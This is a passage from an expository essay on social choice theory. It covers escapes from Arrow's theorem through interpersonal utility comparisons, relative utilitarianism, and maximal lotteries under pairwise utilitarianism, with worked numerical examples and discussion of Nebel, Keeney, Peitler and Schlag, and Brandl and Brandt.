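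If the rule also treats everyone alike, the weights are equal. With two people, the lists (3, 0) and (1, 2) have the same total.

1. It makes no difference who has which utility, so we can put each list in ascending order. This gives (0, 3) and (1, 2).
2. Each person's zero is arbitrary, so we can subtract 2 from the second person's number in both lists. This leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0).
3. These lists contain the same numbers in a different order, so they are equally good, and so were the original lists.

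Repeating the first two steps shows that any two lists with the same total are equally good. If one list has a higher total, we can raise everyone's utility in the other by the same amount until the totals match. By weak Pareto, the raised list is better than the original, and so is the list with the higher total, since it is as good as the raised one.

Comparing levels of utility has a very different result. Suppose Ann and Bob have utilities of 1 and 4 under one outcome and 2 and 3 under another. A group that can compare only levels must rank these outcomes the same way if the 4 becomes 100, because the order of the four utilities stays the same. In conflicts of this kind, the group must therefore always side with the worse-off person or always side with the better-off one, however much the other stands to lose. Roberts recounts that rules of this sort judge each outcome by a single person's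 utility. If the rule treats people alike, that person is whoever holds a fixed rank, such as worst off or best off. If people with lower utility must also count for at least as much as people with higher utility, that person is the worst off, as in the rule associated with John Rawls.

This escape from Arrow's theorem works, but it doesn't depend on vNM utility. The function that turns 4 into 100 does not preserve the ratios between utility differences, which are all that a vNM utility adds to a ranking. Changing person 1's utility for b from 0.9 to 0.5 would matter only if it changed how that number ranked among everyone's utilities.

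Suppose a group of at least three people can compare both units and levels of utility. Suppose also that its rule treats them alike, satisfies strong Pareto, ignores anyone whom a choice doesn't affect, and in at least one case doesn't count narrowing the gap between two people as making things worse. Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that only two kinds of rule meet these conditions. One kind ranks options by total utility whenever the totals differ. The other is leximin, which compares the worst off, then the second worst off if the worst off tie, and so on. Eric Maskin proved in the same year that only ranking by total utility remains if the condition about gaps is replaced with continuity, which means that small changes in utility can't abruptly reverse the group's ranking.

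### Whether arbitrary numbers limit the rule

Roberts thinks even this much comparison allows too few ways of combining people's utilities. Suppose a group considers utilities of 10 and 10 exactly as good as 8 and 14. Since the unit and zero are arbitrary, it must also consider 10 and 10 exactly as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18. It therefore can't become more averse to inequality as the inequality grows, or treat a poor society differently from a rich one with the same gaps in utility.

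Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, argues that these limits come from the numbers and not from welfare itself. If everyone's utilities double, either everyone has become twice as well off or somebody has halved the unit of measurement. A rule that takes only numbers as input can't distinguish the two cases, so if it must ignore a change of unit, it must also ignore a real doubling of welfare. Nebel's rules instead take levels of welfare as input. On his view, a level of welfare, like a mass, is not itself a number, though numbers can represent it.

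Such a rule can include a particular amount of welfare, λ, much as a law of radioactive decay includes a half-life. One of Nebel's examples ranks outcomes by the sum of −e^(−v/λ), where v is each person's welfare. If two people each have welfare λ, the sum is about −0.736, which is better than the −0.742 that results if one has half of λ and the other has twice λ. If everyone's welfare then halves, the sums become −1.213 and −1.147, so the unequal outcome is better. The ranking depends on how much welfare people have but not on the unit used to measure it, because changing the unit changes the numbers for v and λ by the same factor.

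Nebel applies the same idea to Arrow's problem. Suppose welfare can't be compared between people, and each person's own welfare levels can be ordered but the gaps between them can't be measured. A rule can still fix one level for each person and rank outcomes by how many people are above their level. If two outcomes tie, the rule follows person 1's ranking, then person 2's if person 1 is equally well off under both, and so on. In the three-person example, suppose the fixed levels lie between the top two outcomes for persons 2 and 3, and between the bottom two for person 1. Then b puts two people above their levels, while a and c each put one, so the group ranks b first although person 1 prefers a. This rule satisfies strong Pareto and Sen's version of IIA and has no dictator.

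Nebel argues that counting the people who are above their levels doesn't compare one person's welfare with another's, just as we can ask whether one object is hotter than boiling water and another heavier than a kilogram without comparing heat with weight. He seems right, but the rule requires knowing where each person's welfare lies relative to the chosen level, and preferences over lotteries don't contain that information. Person 1's vNM preferences could be the same whether a, b and c were all above the level or all below it.

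So Nebel removes one reason for non-comparability, that the numbers are arbitrary. The other reason remains, because a group that knows only its members' preferences can't respond to anything else about them. Nebel ultimately rejects the general principle behind conditions like non-comparability, though he grants that a theory satisfying it is preferable, all else being equal.

### Who would make the comparisons

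If preferences don't contain comparisons between people's utilities, somebody has to make them. In *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, Keeney (1975) considers having either a benevolent dictator impose a rule from outside or the group make the comparisons itself. He requires that the group's utility never fall when a member's utility rises, and that it respond to at least two members. When outcomes are certain, many rules meet these conditions. For lotteries, he uses Harsanyi's theorem, which leaves only weighted sums with at least two positive weights.

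To find the weights, Keeney first puts each member's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and then asks the dictator to compare moves along different people's scales. Suppose the dictator thinks that taking person 1 from 0 to 0.2 does as much good as taking person 2 from 0 to 1. Person 2's weight is then a fifth of person 1's. If taking person 1 from 0 to 0.8 does as much good as taking person 3 from 0 to 1, person 3's weight is four-fifths of person 1's. Scaled to add up to 1, the three weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The weighted totals are 0.66 for a, 0.55 for b and 0.42 for c, so a comes first instead of b.

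The 0-to-1 scale is only a starting point here, because the dictator's answers correct for any difference in what the scale means to different people. If c later became unavailable, nobody would rescale the utilities, so a would still beat b by 0.66 to 0.55, as IIA requires.

The method's weak point is its reliance on the dictator's judgments. Keeney admits that the dictator must imagine what utilities of 0 and 1 mean to each person and then judge how important the difference is. When the group sets its own weights, every member must make these judgments and all must agree, which he says may be impossible. Choosing the weights is also a group decision of the kind they were supposed to settle, and each member can gain from a larger weight. Keeney claims only that groups often make such comparisons implicitly, not that they are easy.

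A more basic doubt is whether the dictator's questions have answers. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1947 that "every assumption either places restrictions on our empirical data or is meaningless". If the only data are people's choices, it is meaningless by this standard to say that person 2 cares more about b than person 1 does about a, because no choice could show it. Pearce replies that it would then also be meaningless to ask whether the subject of an experiment has feelings or is merely programmed to behave as if it had. He thinks welfare economics has no subject matter without feelings.

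He also does not think comparisons have to be certain. The dying child in his kindergarten example might be so depressed that she barely prefers life to death, but he considers this unlikely and chooses accordingly.

This is a good defence of comparisons when the stakes differ as much as a life and a toy. It helps less with persons 1, 2 and 3, because we know only their preferences among lotteries. Two sympathetic observers could reasonably guess different weights, and the three people's choices would not show which observer was right.

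### Fixing the scale in advance

Relative utilitarianism avoids these guesses by making the scale part of the rule. If m is a person's utility for their worst outcome and M is their utility for their best, the rule replaces each utility U(x) with

(U(x) − m) / (M − m)

and ranks outcomes by the total. A person who is indifferent between all outcomes gets the same number for each. The rule satisfies non-comparability, because rescaling removes any change of zero or unit.

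Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave the first set of axioms for this rule in 1999. One of their axioms weakens IIA so that it covers only redundant outcomes, according to Peitler and Schlag's *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2023). An outcome is redundant if a single lottery over the other outcomes is exactly as good for everyone. For example, if everyone is indifferent between a fourth outcome, d, and an even chance of a and b, then d is redundant and people's opinions about it must not affect how the group ranks the others. Dhillon and Mertens also assume a form of continuity, and their theorem doesn't cover groups in which two people have identical or directly opposed preferences.

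Peitler and Schlag wanted to stay closer to Arrow. They point out that he requires the group both to ignore people's preferences about unavailable outcomes and to rank the available ones in the same way whatever else is available. The pairwise form of IIA used so far follows from these two requirements together. Peitler and Schlag relax one requirement at a time, and in each case only for outcomes that are not "comparable". An outcome is comparable to some others if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over them, which may differ from person to person. For example, if each of three people thinks d is exactly as bad as their own worst outcome among a, b and c, then d is comparable to those outcomes. But d isn't redundant, because no single lottery over a, b and c gives all three people their worst outcome.

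Suppose a rule meets either relaxed demand, satisfies strong Pareto, treats people equally and gives the group vNM preferences. With at least ten possible outcomes for three people, and two more for each extra person, the rule must be relative utilitarianism. If the group must ignore preferences about unavailable outcomes, each person's scale runs from their worst to their best available outcome. If the group must rank outcomes the same way whatever else is available, each scale runs from the person's worst to their best possible outcome. The proof for scales based on available outcomes goes roughly as follows.

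1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the rescaled utilities, plus a constant.
2. Consider three outcomes, each of which is best for one person and worst for the other two. Exchanging two people's preferences has the same effect as exchanging the names of two of the outcomes. The axioms imply that neither exchange can matter, so the group is indifferent between all three.
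3. Under each of these outcomes, one person has a rescaled utility of 1 and the others have 0. Apart from the constant, the group's utility is therefore that person's weight. Since the group is indifferent, the weights are equal.
4. We can add three outcomes like these to any others without extending anyone's scale. They are comparable to the others, so adding or removing them doesn't change how the group ranks the rest, and the weights must have been equal all along.

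The rule weights everyone equally because the axioms forbid it from using anything that could distinguish one person's stake from another's. This is a kind of impartiality, but it gives no reason to think that the stakes are equal.

### What rescaling costs

In the three-person example, person 1 ranks c below both a and b, so c is not comparable to them. The axioms therefore allow c to affect how the group ranks a and b, which it does here.

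| Situation | Total for a | Total for b | Group prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three outcomes, original preferences | 1.4 | 1.9 | b |
| c removed, and everyone rescaled | 2 | 1 | a |
| c kept, but person 1 moves it above b | 1.4 | 1 | a |

In the second row, each person gives 1 to whichever of a and b they prefer and 0 to the other, so the rule amounts to a majority vote, as it does for every other pair. If the scale depends on which outcomes are available, the group therefore chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, which is Condorcet's cycle. The group's ranking within any one set of available outcomes is still transitive, but no single transitive ranking matches its choices from all the sets.

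In the third row, person 1 used to think c much worse than b and now puts it halfway between b and a. This could happen if c rose from 0 to 0.95 on person 1's old scale while a and b stayed at 1 and 0.9. Nobody has changed their mind about a and b. Basing the scale on all possible outcomes solves the problem in the second row, because b still beats a when c is possible but unavailable. But the problem in the third row then arises even when c is unavailable, so the group's choice between a and b depends on person 1's opinion of something the group can't choose.

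The choice of scale can change which policy is ranked higher. Peitler and Schlag consider a monopolist who either charges price-sensitive customers $20 and the rest $35, or charges everyone $30. Consumer surplus, the total difference between what customers would have paid and what they do pay, is $71,250 with two prices and $82,500 with one. Economists usually add these dollars directly, which favours the single price. If each group's scale instead runs from 0 for buying nothing to 1 for buying at a price of zero, the single price lowers the price-sensitive group's utility from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the other group's from 0.25 to about 0.33. When the groups are equally large, relative utilitarianism therefore favours two prices. If the scale covers only these two policies, each group gets 1 from one policy and 0 from the other, and the result is a tie.

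### Does rescaling compare people after all?

Dhillon and Mertens thought their theorem disproved the common belief that social choice needs interpersonal comparisons. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, accepts that the rule satisfies non-comparability but denies that it avoids interpersonal comparisons.

He argues that non-comparability excludes comparisons that depend on anyone's choice of zero or unit, but allows comparisons of ratios between utility gaps, which are the same for every choice. For example, b is nine-tenths of the way from worst to best for person 1, while c is a fifth of the way for person 2, and these fractions stay the same however we write their utilities. IIA prevents the group from using such facts to rank two outcomes, because a ratio between gaps requires a third outcome. Giving up IIA therefore allows comparisons that non-comparability never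 ruled out.

The Borda count compares how many outcomes each person ranks below a given one, and this number doesn't depend on units either. Baccelli says the Borda count compares something about people other than their welfare. He concludes that every escape from Arrow's theorem involves comparing either people's welfare or some other information about them. Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had considered a similar claim and doubted that it was very profound, since even choosing a dictator requires comparing something. Baccelli answers that choosing a dictator requires comparing only people's names.

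His account seems right, and it makes clear that when utilities come from preferences over lotteries, relative utilitarianism compares chances, such as the 90 per cent chance of a that person 1 considers as good as b. We can observe these chances, which is an advantage over Keeney's weights. But whether they measure what matters is as debatable as it was for Harsanyi's sum.

Baccelli also describes a way to keep both IIA and a ban on comparing units. If each person's utility is always positive and has a natural zero, a rule can multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. Multiplying person 3's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten, which doesn't affect the ranking. But vNM utilities have no natural zero, and the ranking can depend on where we put it. If we put everyone's zero one unit below their worst outcome, the products are 2.8 for a, 3.8 for b and 2.4 for c. If we instead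 put person 3's zero a tenth of a unit below b, their worst outcome, the products are 1, 0.38 and 1.32, and b falls from first place to last.

### Whether IIA is worth keeping

Pearce thinks a rational and sympathetic observer has to violate IIA. He imagines an observer who knows how everyone ranks the outcomes but not what the outcomes would be like for them. She considers many possible states of the world, each specifying what every outcome would be like for every person. People's rankings rule out some of these states. She then ranks the outcomes by adding up how good each one is in the remaining states, using numbers that already include her probabilities for those states.

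The observer's ranking is complete and transitive, and she can produce one for any profile. If she respects unanimous preferences in each state, her ranking satisfies weak Pareto, and if she treats people alike, no one is a dictator. Arrow's theorem then implies that she must violate IIA. Pearce concludes that the information IIA excludes is valuable to every such observer.

The biblical judgement of Solomon, which Piotr Dworczak suggested to Pearce, shows how this information can help. Two women claim a baby, and Solomon proposes cutting it in half. Each woman would most like to have the baby herself. If the first would rather the baby go to the second than die, while the second would rather it die than go to the first, Solomon gives it to the first. If these attitudes are reversed, he gives it to the second. The women's preferences about who gets the living baby are the same in both cases,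 so IIA would require the same decision.

Arrow defended IIA with the example of a candidate who dies after an election. He thought the group should delete the dead candidate's name from every ballot and choose as if the candidate had never stood. Pearce answers that the candidate can no longer be chosen but may still be relevant as information. If c dies in the three-person example, deleting c's name and rescaling changes the group's choice from b to a, although b had won and is still alive. Keeping the old scale leaves b the winner. Pearce has the better argument, but only against deleting the name and rescaling, because a sum with fixed weights satisfies Sen's version of IIA and would also have kept b.

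His argument about the observer supports giving up IIA more than it supports relative utilitarianism. The observer would use everything she knew about c, including what it was. If person 1 thought c terrible because it meant losing a leg, the observer might conclude that the difference between a and b was minor, but she might not if c meant losing a game of cards. Relative utilitarianism treats these cases alike because it uses only c's position on person 1's scale.

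Peitler and Schlag object to both of Arrow's demands. They extend Pearce's kindergarten example to argue against ignoring unavailable outcomes. For each of the four healthy children, they add an outcome in which only that child dies and the others get their 1,001 toys. These outcomes are unavailable but possible, so they count if the scale covers all possible outcomes. The difference between 1,000 and 1,001 toys almost vanishes when compared with a child's own death, so the sum favours curing the fifth child. Peitler and Schlag also argue against ranking outcomes in the same way whatever else is available. They cite Sen's example of a polite guest who won't take the last apple but would take the same apple if there were two. What is fair may likewise depend on what is available.

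The kindergarten example works because Peitler and Schlag chose the right outcomes to add. Suppose they had instead added a single outcome, in which the four healthy children get 999 toys and the fifth is cured. If each toy matters equally to the four, a thousand toys would then have a utility of 0.5 for each of them. The utilities would sum to 4 for the extra toys and 3 for the cure, so the sick child would die.

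The best reason to keep IIA is that if a third outcome can change how the group ranks two others, whoever decides which outcomes to consider has power over the result. Suppose the three people are choosing only between a and b, and the rescaled totals are 2 to 1 for a. Person 2, who wants b, can propose c. Even though c comes last, adding it changes the totals to 1.9 to 1.4 in favour of b. Peitler and Schlag make a related complaint about Yves Sprumont's rule, which takes the set of relevant outcomes as given. They say that a planner who could hand-pick the set could justify nearly any decision.

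Their own scales are harder to abuse, because they are fixed by either the available outcomes or the possible ones. But person 2's manoeuvre still works against a scale based on available outcomes whenever people can propose new ones. With a scale based on possible outcomes, people can argue about what counts as possible instead. Suppose someone adds a fourth outcome that persons 1 and 3 find middling but that person 2 dreads, at −4 on the old scale. Person 2's range is now five times as long, so each difference within it counts for a fifth as much. Dreading the new outcome therefore reduces person 2's influence over the choice between a and b, which a wins by 2.2 to 1.9.

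A group can prevent manoeuvres like these by agreeing on the list of outcomes before any dispute arises. But the list still determines how much each person's preferences count, so agreeing on it amounts to agreeing on weights. Keeney's method at least requires the group to state those weights openly. Once the group has stated them, adding an outcome to the list doesn't change how it ranks a and b.

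## Giving up expected utility for the group's preferences

Brandl and Brandt take a different way out of Arrow's theorem from comparing people's utilities or letting a third outcome affect how the group ranks two others. They drop the requirement that preferences over lotteries, including the group's, be transitive and satisfy vNM independence, and they keep strong Pareto, a form of IIA and equal treatment of people. They quote a 1951 passage in which Arrow suggested that a broader concept of rationality, one that took probability distributions over the options into account, might resolve his paradox.

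### Choosing without a ranking

Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1971 that if a group can choose any mixture of the outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves, and its preferences meet two conditions, it always has a best option, meaning one to which it prefers no other. This is true even if its preferences run in a circle. The usual argument for transitivity, that a group with circular preferences has no best option, assumes that the group has to pick a sure outcome.

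- Continuity. A strict preference between two lotteries survives any small enough change in either of them. This implies the vNM continuity axiom.
- Convexity. If two lotteries are both better than p, so is every mixture of the two. The same holds for lotteries that are worse than p, at least as good as p, or at most as good as p.

All vNM preferences meet both conditions, and so do many preferences that contain cycles.

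Brandl and Brandt add that such a group also chooses consistently. If it chooses a lottery from a set, it also chooses that lottery from any subset that contains it. If it chooses a lottery from each of two sets, it also chooses that lottery when both sets and all their mixtures are available. They prove that a choice function meets both conditions exactly when it always picks the best lotteries according to some continuous and convex preference. They conclude that people who worry about a government with cyclic preferences are confusing transitivity with rationality. This persuades only those who think these two kinds of consistency are enough, because stronger versions of the second imply transitivity.

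Diamond wanted the group to prefer a coin toss between Ann and Bob over choosing either one outright. Giving up independence doesn't produce this preference, because if the group is indifferent between treating Ann and treating Bob, convexity still makes the toss exactly as good as either.

### A number for each pair of lotteries

A vNM utility function gives each lottery a number. A skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility function, which Peter Fishburn introduced in 1982, instead gives a number φ(p, q) to each pair of lotteries. The person prefers p to q if the number is positive, prefers q to p if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). "Bilinear" means that the numbers for pairs of sure outcomes determine all the others:

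φ(p, q) = the sum, over all outcomes x and y, of p(x) × q(y) × φ(x, y),

where p(x) is the chance of x under p and q(y) is the chance of y under q. If we draw x from p and y from q independently, this is the average value of φ(x, y).

A vNM preference is the special case in which φ(p, q) = U(p) − U(q). Person 1's utilities for a, b and c are 1, 0.9 and 0, so φ(a, b) is 0.1, φ(b, c) is 0.9, and φ(a, c) has to be their sum, 1. SSB utility drops this restriction, so it allows cycles and violations of independence.

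A preference has an SSB utility function exactly when it satisfies continuity, convexity and a technical condition called symmetry. Fishburn explained symmetry as the idea that the degree to which someone prefers p to q is equal in size and opposite in sign to the degree to which they prefer q to p. He wasn't sure whether this was a testable hypothesis or just a convention.

### The only way to extend a ranking to lotteries

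Brandl and Brandt's first theorem identifies the individual preferences that a group can combine. They assume at least four outcomes, and SSB preferences for the group and its members. The rule must treat people alike and satisfy Pareto indifference, strong Pareto and Kalai and Schmeidler's weaker IIA, which covers all the lotteries on a set of outcomes together. The permitted preferences must also be varied enough:

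- renaming the outcomes in a permitted preference gives another permitted preference,
- reversing a permitted preference does too,
- people may be indifferent between everything, and
- whatever preferences a person has over up to four outcomes, they could have the same ones and think some further outcome worse than all of these.

Under these conditions, φ(x, y) must have the same value, which we can set to 1, whenever a person prefers x to y. Each person therefore prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better outcome when we draw from both independently. Person 1 can no longer consider b as good as a 90 per cent chance of a. A gamble between a and c gives a better outcome than b exactly when it produces a, so person 1 must prefer the gamble if the chance of a is above 50 per cent and b if it is below.

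To see why, suppose person 1 has the original utilities, an opponent gives a, b and c the utilities 0, 0.5 and 1, and everyone else is indifferent.

1. The group must be indifferent between a and b. If it preferred a, it would be siding with person 1 against the opponent. As in the proof of Arrow's theorem, it would then have to side with person 1 on every pair, and would prefer b to a if the two people exchanged preferences. But the rule treats people alike, so the exchange can't make any difference.
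2. The same argument applies to the other pairs. The group's φ is therefore zero for every pair of outcomes, and so for every pair of lotteries on a, b and c.
3. Both people, however, prefer b to a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a and a 40 per cent chance of c. Person 1 compares 0.9 with 0.6, and the opponent compares 0.5 with 0.4. By strong Pareto the group must prefer b, which contradicts step 2.

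The contradiction arises unless the opponent's preferences are exactly the reverse of person 1's. Everyone who ranks the outcomes in the order a, b, c must therefore have the same preferences over lotteries on them. Swapping the names of a and c must then have the same effect as reversing the preferences, so b is exactly halfway between a and c, and φ(a, b) = φ(b, c).

We can find the remaining number, φ(a, c), by adding a fourth outcome, d, that is worse than the others. The same reasoning gives φ(a, c) = φ(c, d) when applied to a, c and d, and φ(b, c) = φ(c, d) when applied to b, c and d. So φ(a, c) = φ(b, c), and all the numbers are equal. For a vNM preference, φ(a, c) would have to equal φ(a, b) + φ(b, c), which would make it twice as large as either.

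Giving up expected utility for the group alone is therefore not enough, and the members have to give it up too. If people may have any vNM preferences over four or more outcomes, no rule that treats them alike meets Arrow's conditions, even if the group's preferences can cycle.

The preferences that remain violate independence. Someone with these preferences who ranks a above b and b above c is indifferent between b and an even chance of a or c. Independence requires the person to stay indifferent when each option is mixed equally with a. The first mixture is an even chance of a or b, and the second is a 3/4 chance of a and a 1/4 chance of c. If we draw once from each, the second gives the better outcome with probability 3/8 and the first with probability 2/8, so the person prefers the second.

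### Adding up majorities

By the second theorem, if everyone has preferences of this kind and there are at least five outcomes, any rule that satisfies Pareto indifference, strong Pareto and IIA adds up the members' φ functions with fixed positive weights. The weights are equal if the rule treats people alike. Brandl and Brandt call this rule pairwise utilitarianism and describe their theorem as an intermediary between Arrow's and Harsanyi's, because Arrow's conditions lead to a sum like Harsanyi's. IIA keeps the weights the same across profiles, whereas Harsanyi's weights could change.

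For two sure outcomes, the sum is the majority margin, which is the number of members who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second, so the group agrees with the majority. To compare lotteries p and q, suppose we draw an outcome from each and pick a member at random. The group prefers p if that member is more likely to prefer p's outcome than q's.

This result depends on how much IIA covers. Suppose one person ranks the outcomes a, b, c from best to worst, and another ranks them c, a, b. The choice is between b and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of a and a 60 per cent chance of c. The first person prefers b, but has only a 60 per cent chance of doing better with b than with the gamble. The second is sure to do better with the gamble, so the group prefers the gamble. Now suppose the first person's ranking changes to b, a, c and the second's to c, b, a. The first still prefers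 b and the second still prefers the gamble. But the first is now sure to do better with b, while the second has only a 60 per cent chance of doing better with the gamble, so the group prefers b.

Le Breton's and Mongin's theorems apply IIA to every pair of lotteries, which rules out reversals like this one. Brandl and Brandt say that their own theorem would also become an impossibility under a condition this strong. They consider the condition too demanding because it ignores that lotteries are made up of outcomes. Their escape therefore requires weakening both IIA and the requirements on preferences.

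### Why there is always a best lottery

Brandl and Brandt illustrate the rule with 100 delegates who must divide a country's tax budget among four departments. Four parties have each proposed a budget. A mixture of these proposals is a compromise budget rather than a gamble, and its probabilities are the shares given to each proposal.

| Department | A | B | C | D | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
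| Education | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25.0% |
| Transportation | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 26.7% |
| Health | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30.0% |
| Military | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 18.3% |

Twenty-five delegates rank the four proposals in the order A, B, C, D. Twenty rank them B, A, C, D, forty-five rank them C, A, D, B, and ten rank them D, B, C, A. Seventy delegates therefore prefer A to B and thirty prefer B to A, a margin of 40 for A. The other margins are calculated the same way.

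| Margin of | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | −10 | 80 |
| B | −40 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| C | 10 | −10 | 0 | 80 |
| D | −80 | 10 | −80 | 0 |

Proposal A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while D loses heavily to both A and C. So every proposal loses to at least one other.

We can treat the table as a game in which two players each name a proposal, and the second pays the first the margin of the first's proposal over the second's. By the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, the first player can guarantee some average payment by choosing at random in the right proportions, and the second can prevent a higher average. Both players are in the same position, so this payment must be zero. The first player therefore has a mixture whose average margin over every proposal, and so over every other mixture, is at least zero, which makes it a best option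 for the group.

When three options form a cycle, each one's share of the mixture is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 10 between B and C, 10 between C and A, and 40 between A and B, so A gets 1/6, B gets 1/6 and C gets 2/3. Against A, this mixture loses 20/3 through its share of B and gains 20/3 through its share of C, so the two tie. The mixture also ties with B and C, and it beats D by 65. If D's party withdraws its proposal, the mixture stays the same.

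The budget example requires the delegates to treat compromises as lotteries. Any delegate who ranks the proposals in the order A, B, C, D must be indifferent between C and an equal mixture of A and D, whatever the departments would do with the money. Brandl and Brandt admit that this leaves out diminishing returns to spending and cases where one department's work depends on another's.

For persons 1, 2 and 3, the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a are all 1, so the best lottery gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. The group still prefers a to b, but it has no reason to choose a for certain, because it prefers c to a. The best lottery only ties with every other lottery. Brandl and Brandt say this is unusual and results from the contrived symmetry of the example.

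Lotteries chosen this way are called maximal lotteries. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), Germain Kreweras first considered them in 1965, and Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984. The paper also notes that a computer can find them efficiently. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies them to AI training.

Maximal lotteries offer some protection against people who manipulate the list of options. Suppose the group would choose a and b with probability 1/2 each, and someone adds b′, a near-copy of b that everyone ranks next to it. Then a keeps its 1/2, and b and b′ split the other 1/2 in the same proportions as if they were the only options. Also, if two groups would each choose the same maximal lottery, they still choose it after merging. No rule that avoids chance can have both properties. *Consistent Probabilistic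 Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) proves that maximal lotteries are the only rule with both, given some mild background conditions and an unlimited supply of possible options.

The protection doesn't cover genuinely different options. If only a and b are available, a wins by two votes to one. If person 2 then proposes c, the probability of b rises from 0 to 1/3. The group still prefers a to b, as IIA requires, but adding c changes what it chooses.

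### If everyone keeps expected utility

Only approval voting remains if the group and its members keep vNM preferences, and a disagreement between two people shows why. Suppose one person ranks the outcomes a, b, c, another ranks them c, a, b, and everybody else is indifferent. The two disagree about a and c, and about b and c. By the same argument as before, a rule that treats people alike and satisfies IIA must make the group indifferent between the outcomes in each pair. If the group's preferences are transitive, the group is then indifferent between a and b. But both people prefer a to b, so this violates strong Pareto.

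Such conflicts can be prevented only if nobody distinguishes more than two grades of outcome. Brandl and Brandt prove this assuming that people may be indifferent between all outcomes, and that any permitted preferences are still permitted when they are reversed or the outcomes are renamed. If there are at least four outcomes, and people may divide any four of them into two grades however they like, only one rule treats people alike and meets Arrow's conditions. It sets the group's utility for an outcome to the number of people who put it in their upper grade, and ranks lotteries by expected utility. Adding utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 satisfies IIA here because the gap between the grades is always 1, so removing an outcome can't stretch anyone's scale.

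If persons 1, 2 and 3 approved of every outcome they rated 0.5 or higher, b would get two approvals and a and c would get one each. If person 1, who slightly prefers a to b, approved only of a, the three outcomes would tie.

### Cycles and money pumps

Pairwise utilitarianism lets people rank the sure outcomes in any order, but with four or more outcomes a single person's preferences over lotteries can then cycle. This is the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, named after two mathematicians who described it in 1959. Suppose someone ranks the outcomes a, b, c, d and compares three lotteries:

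- p, which gives c for certain,
- q, which gives a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5, and
- r, which gives b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

The person prefers p to q because q produces d with probability 3/5. They prefer q to r because q produces the better outcome with probability 10/25, and r does with probability 9/25. They prefer r to p because r produces b with probability 3/5.

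The standard objection to such preferences is the money pump. Someone who has q would pay a little each time to exchange q for p, p for r, and r for q. They would then have the lottery they started with, but less money. Fishburn replied that this argument "applies transitive thinking" about money to a person whose preferences aren't transitive. The reply doesn't explain why somebody who cares about money should accept losing it.

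Brandl and Brandt's better answer is that the pump works by offering only two lotteries at a time. If every mixture of the three were available, the person could choose p with probability 1/11 and q and r with probability 5/11 each, and would then prefer none of the three to that mixture. But this protects them only until the draw. If it produces c, they have p again, and the trades can begin. A group has the same difficulty. If persons 1, 2 and 3 hold their lottery and it produces a, two of them would rather have c, so the lottery settles the choice only if the group commits to the result.

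In defence of the group's preferences, Brandl and Brandt point out that transitivity has drawbacks too. A Borda count over all possible options gives a transitive ranking, but the choice among the available options may then depend on opinions about the unavailable ones. A Borda count over just the available options avoids this, but it may choose an option from three and reject it when one of the other two is removed. The same dilemma arose in choosing the scale for relative utilitarianism. By Arrow's theorem, some version of this dilemma arises for every rule that satisfies Pareto, unless the rule has a dictator or allows the group to have cyclic preferences.

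### What happens to strength of preference

A more serious objection is that the rule discards the information that made vNM utility look like an escape from Arrow's theorem. Persons 1, 2 and 3 get the same lottery whether person 1 assigns b a utility of 0.9 or 0.1. The group's preferences do vary in strength, since a margin of 40 counts for more than a margin of 10, but that strength depends only on how many people are on each side.

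The loss can be severe if people actually have vNM preferences, because a rule designed to satisfy Pareto can then choose something that everyone considers worse than an available alternative. Suppose each of the three people gives a utility of 1 to their favorite of a, b and c, 0.6 to their second choice and 0 to their last, and all three give 0.59 to a compromise, d. Each of a, b and c then beats d by two votes to one, so the rule still picks the lottery that gives a, b and c a probability of 1/3 each. That lottery's expected utility is about 0.53 for everybody, so all three would rather have d.

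Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their form of utilitarianism is restrictive and no more utilitarian than approval voting or the Borda count. They add that vNM utilities only represent preferences over lotteries. In the example, however, those preferences favour d. The rule respects unanimity only if people choose whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better outcome.

Taken literally, this means that someone would turn down $500 for certain for a 51 per cent chance of $501 and a 49 per cent chance of nothing. It is hard to believe that many people would. The evidence that Brandl and Brandt cite supports giving up expected utility more than it supports this particular replacement. They mention the Allais paradox, a set of choices from 1953 in which people's answers often conflict with independence. They also mention Pavlo Blavatskyy, who characterised this way of comparing lotteries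 in 2006 and cites many experiments that support one of its features: in the triangle of lotteries on three outcomes, the lines that connect equally good lotteries converge, whereas under expected utility they are parallel.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018) ran the most direct test in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, offering 100 participants 11 triples of lotteries designed, like p, q and r, to see whether people's choices would cycle. They reported evidence of cycles, which Brandl and Brandt count as significant support for the preferences they propose. Birnbaum (2020) objected in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* that the original statistical tests can't properly separate cyclic preferences from a mixture of transitive ones. Butler (2020) answered in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* that the reanalysis generally supports the original evidence,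 but he remained agnostic about the direction of any cycles. The direction matters for pairwise utilitarianism, because a person who preferred q to p, r to q and p to r would violate transitivity without ever choosing the more probable winner.

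## When people disagree about probabilities

Every approach so far assumes that people agree on the probability of each outcome in a lottery. This is reasonable for a roulette wheel, but not for a horse race, a new law or an untried medicine, where people have to rely on their own estimates.

Leonard Savage extended expected utility to such choices in 1954. In his theory people choose between acts, and an act assigns an outcome to each state, meaning each way the uncertain facts could turn out. The description of an act includes no probabilities. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms, the person chooses as if they had a probability q(s) for each state and a utility U for each outcome, and ranked an act f by

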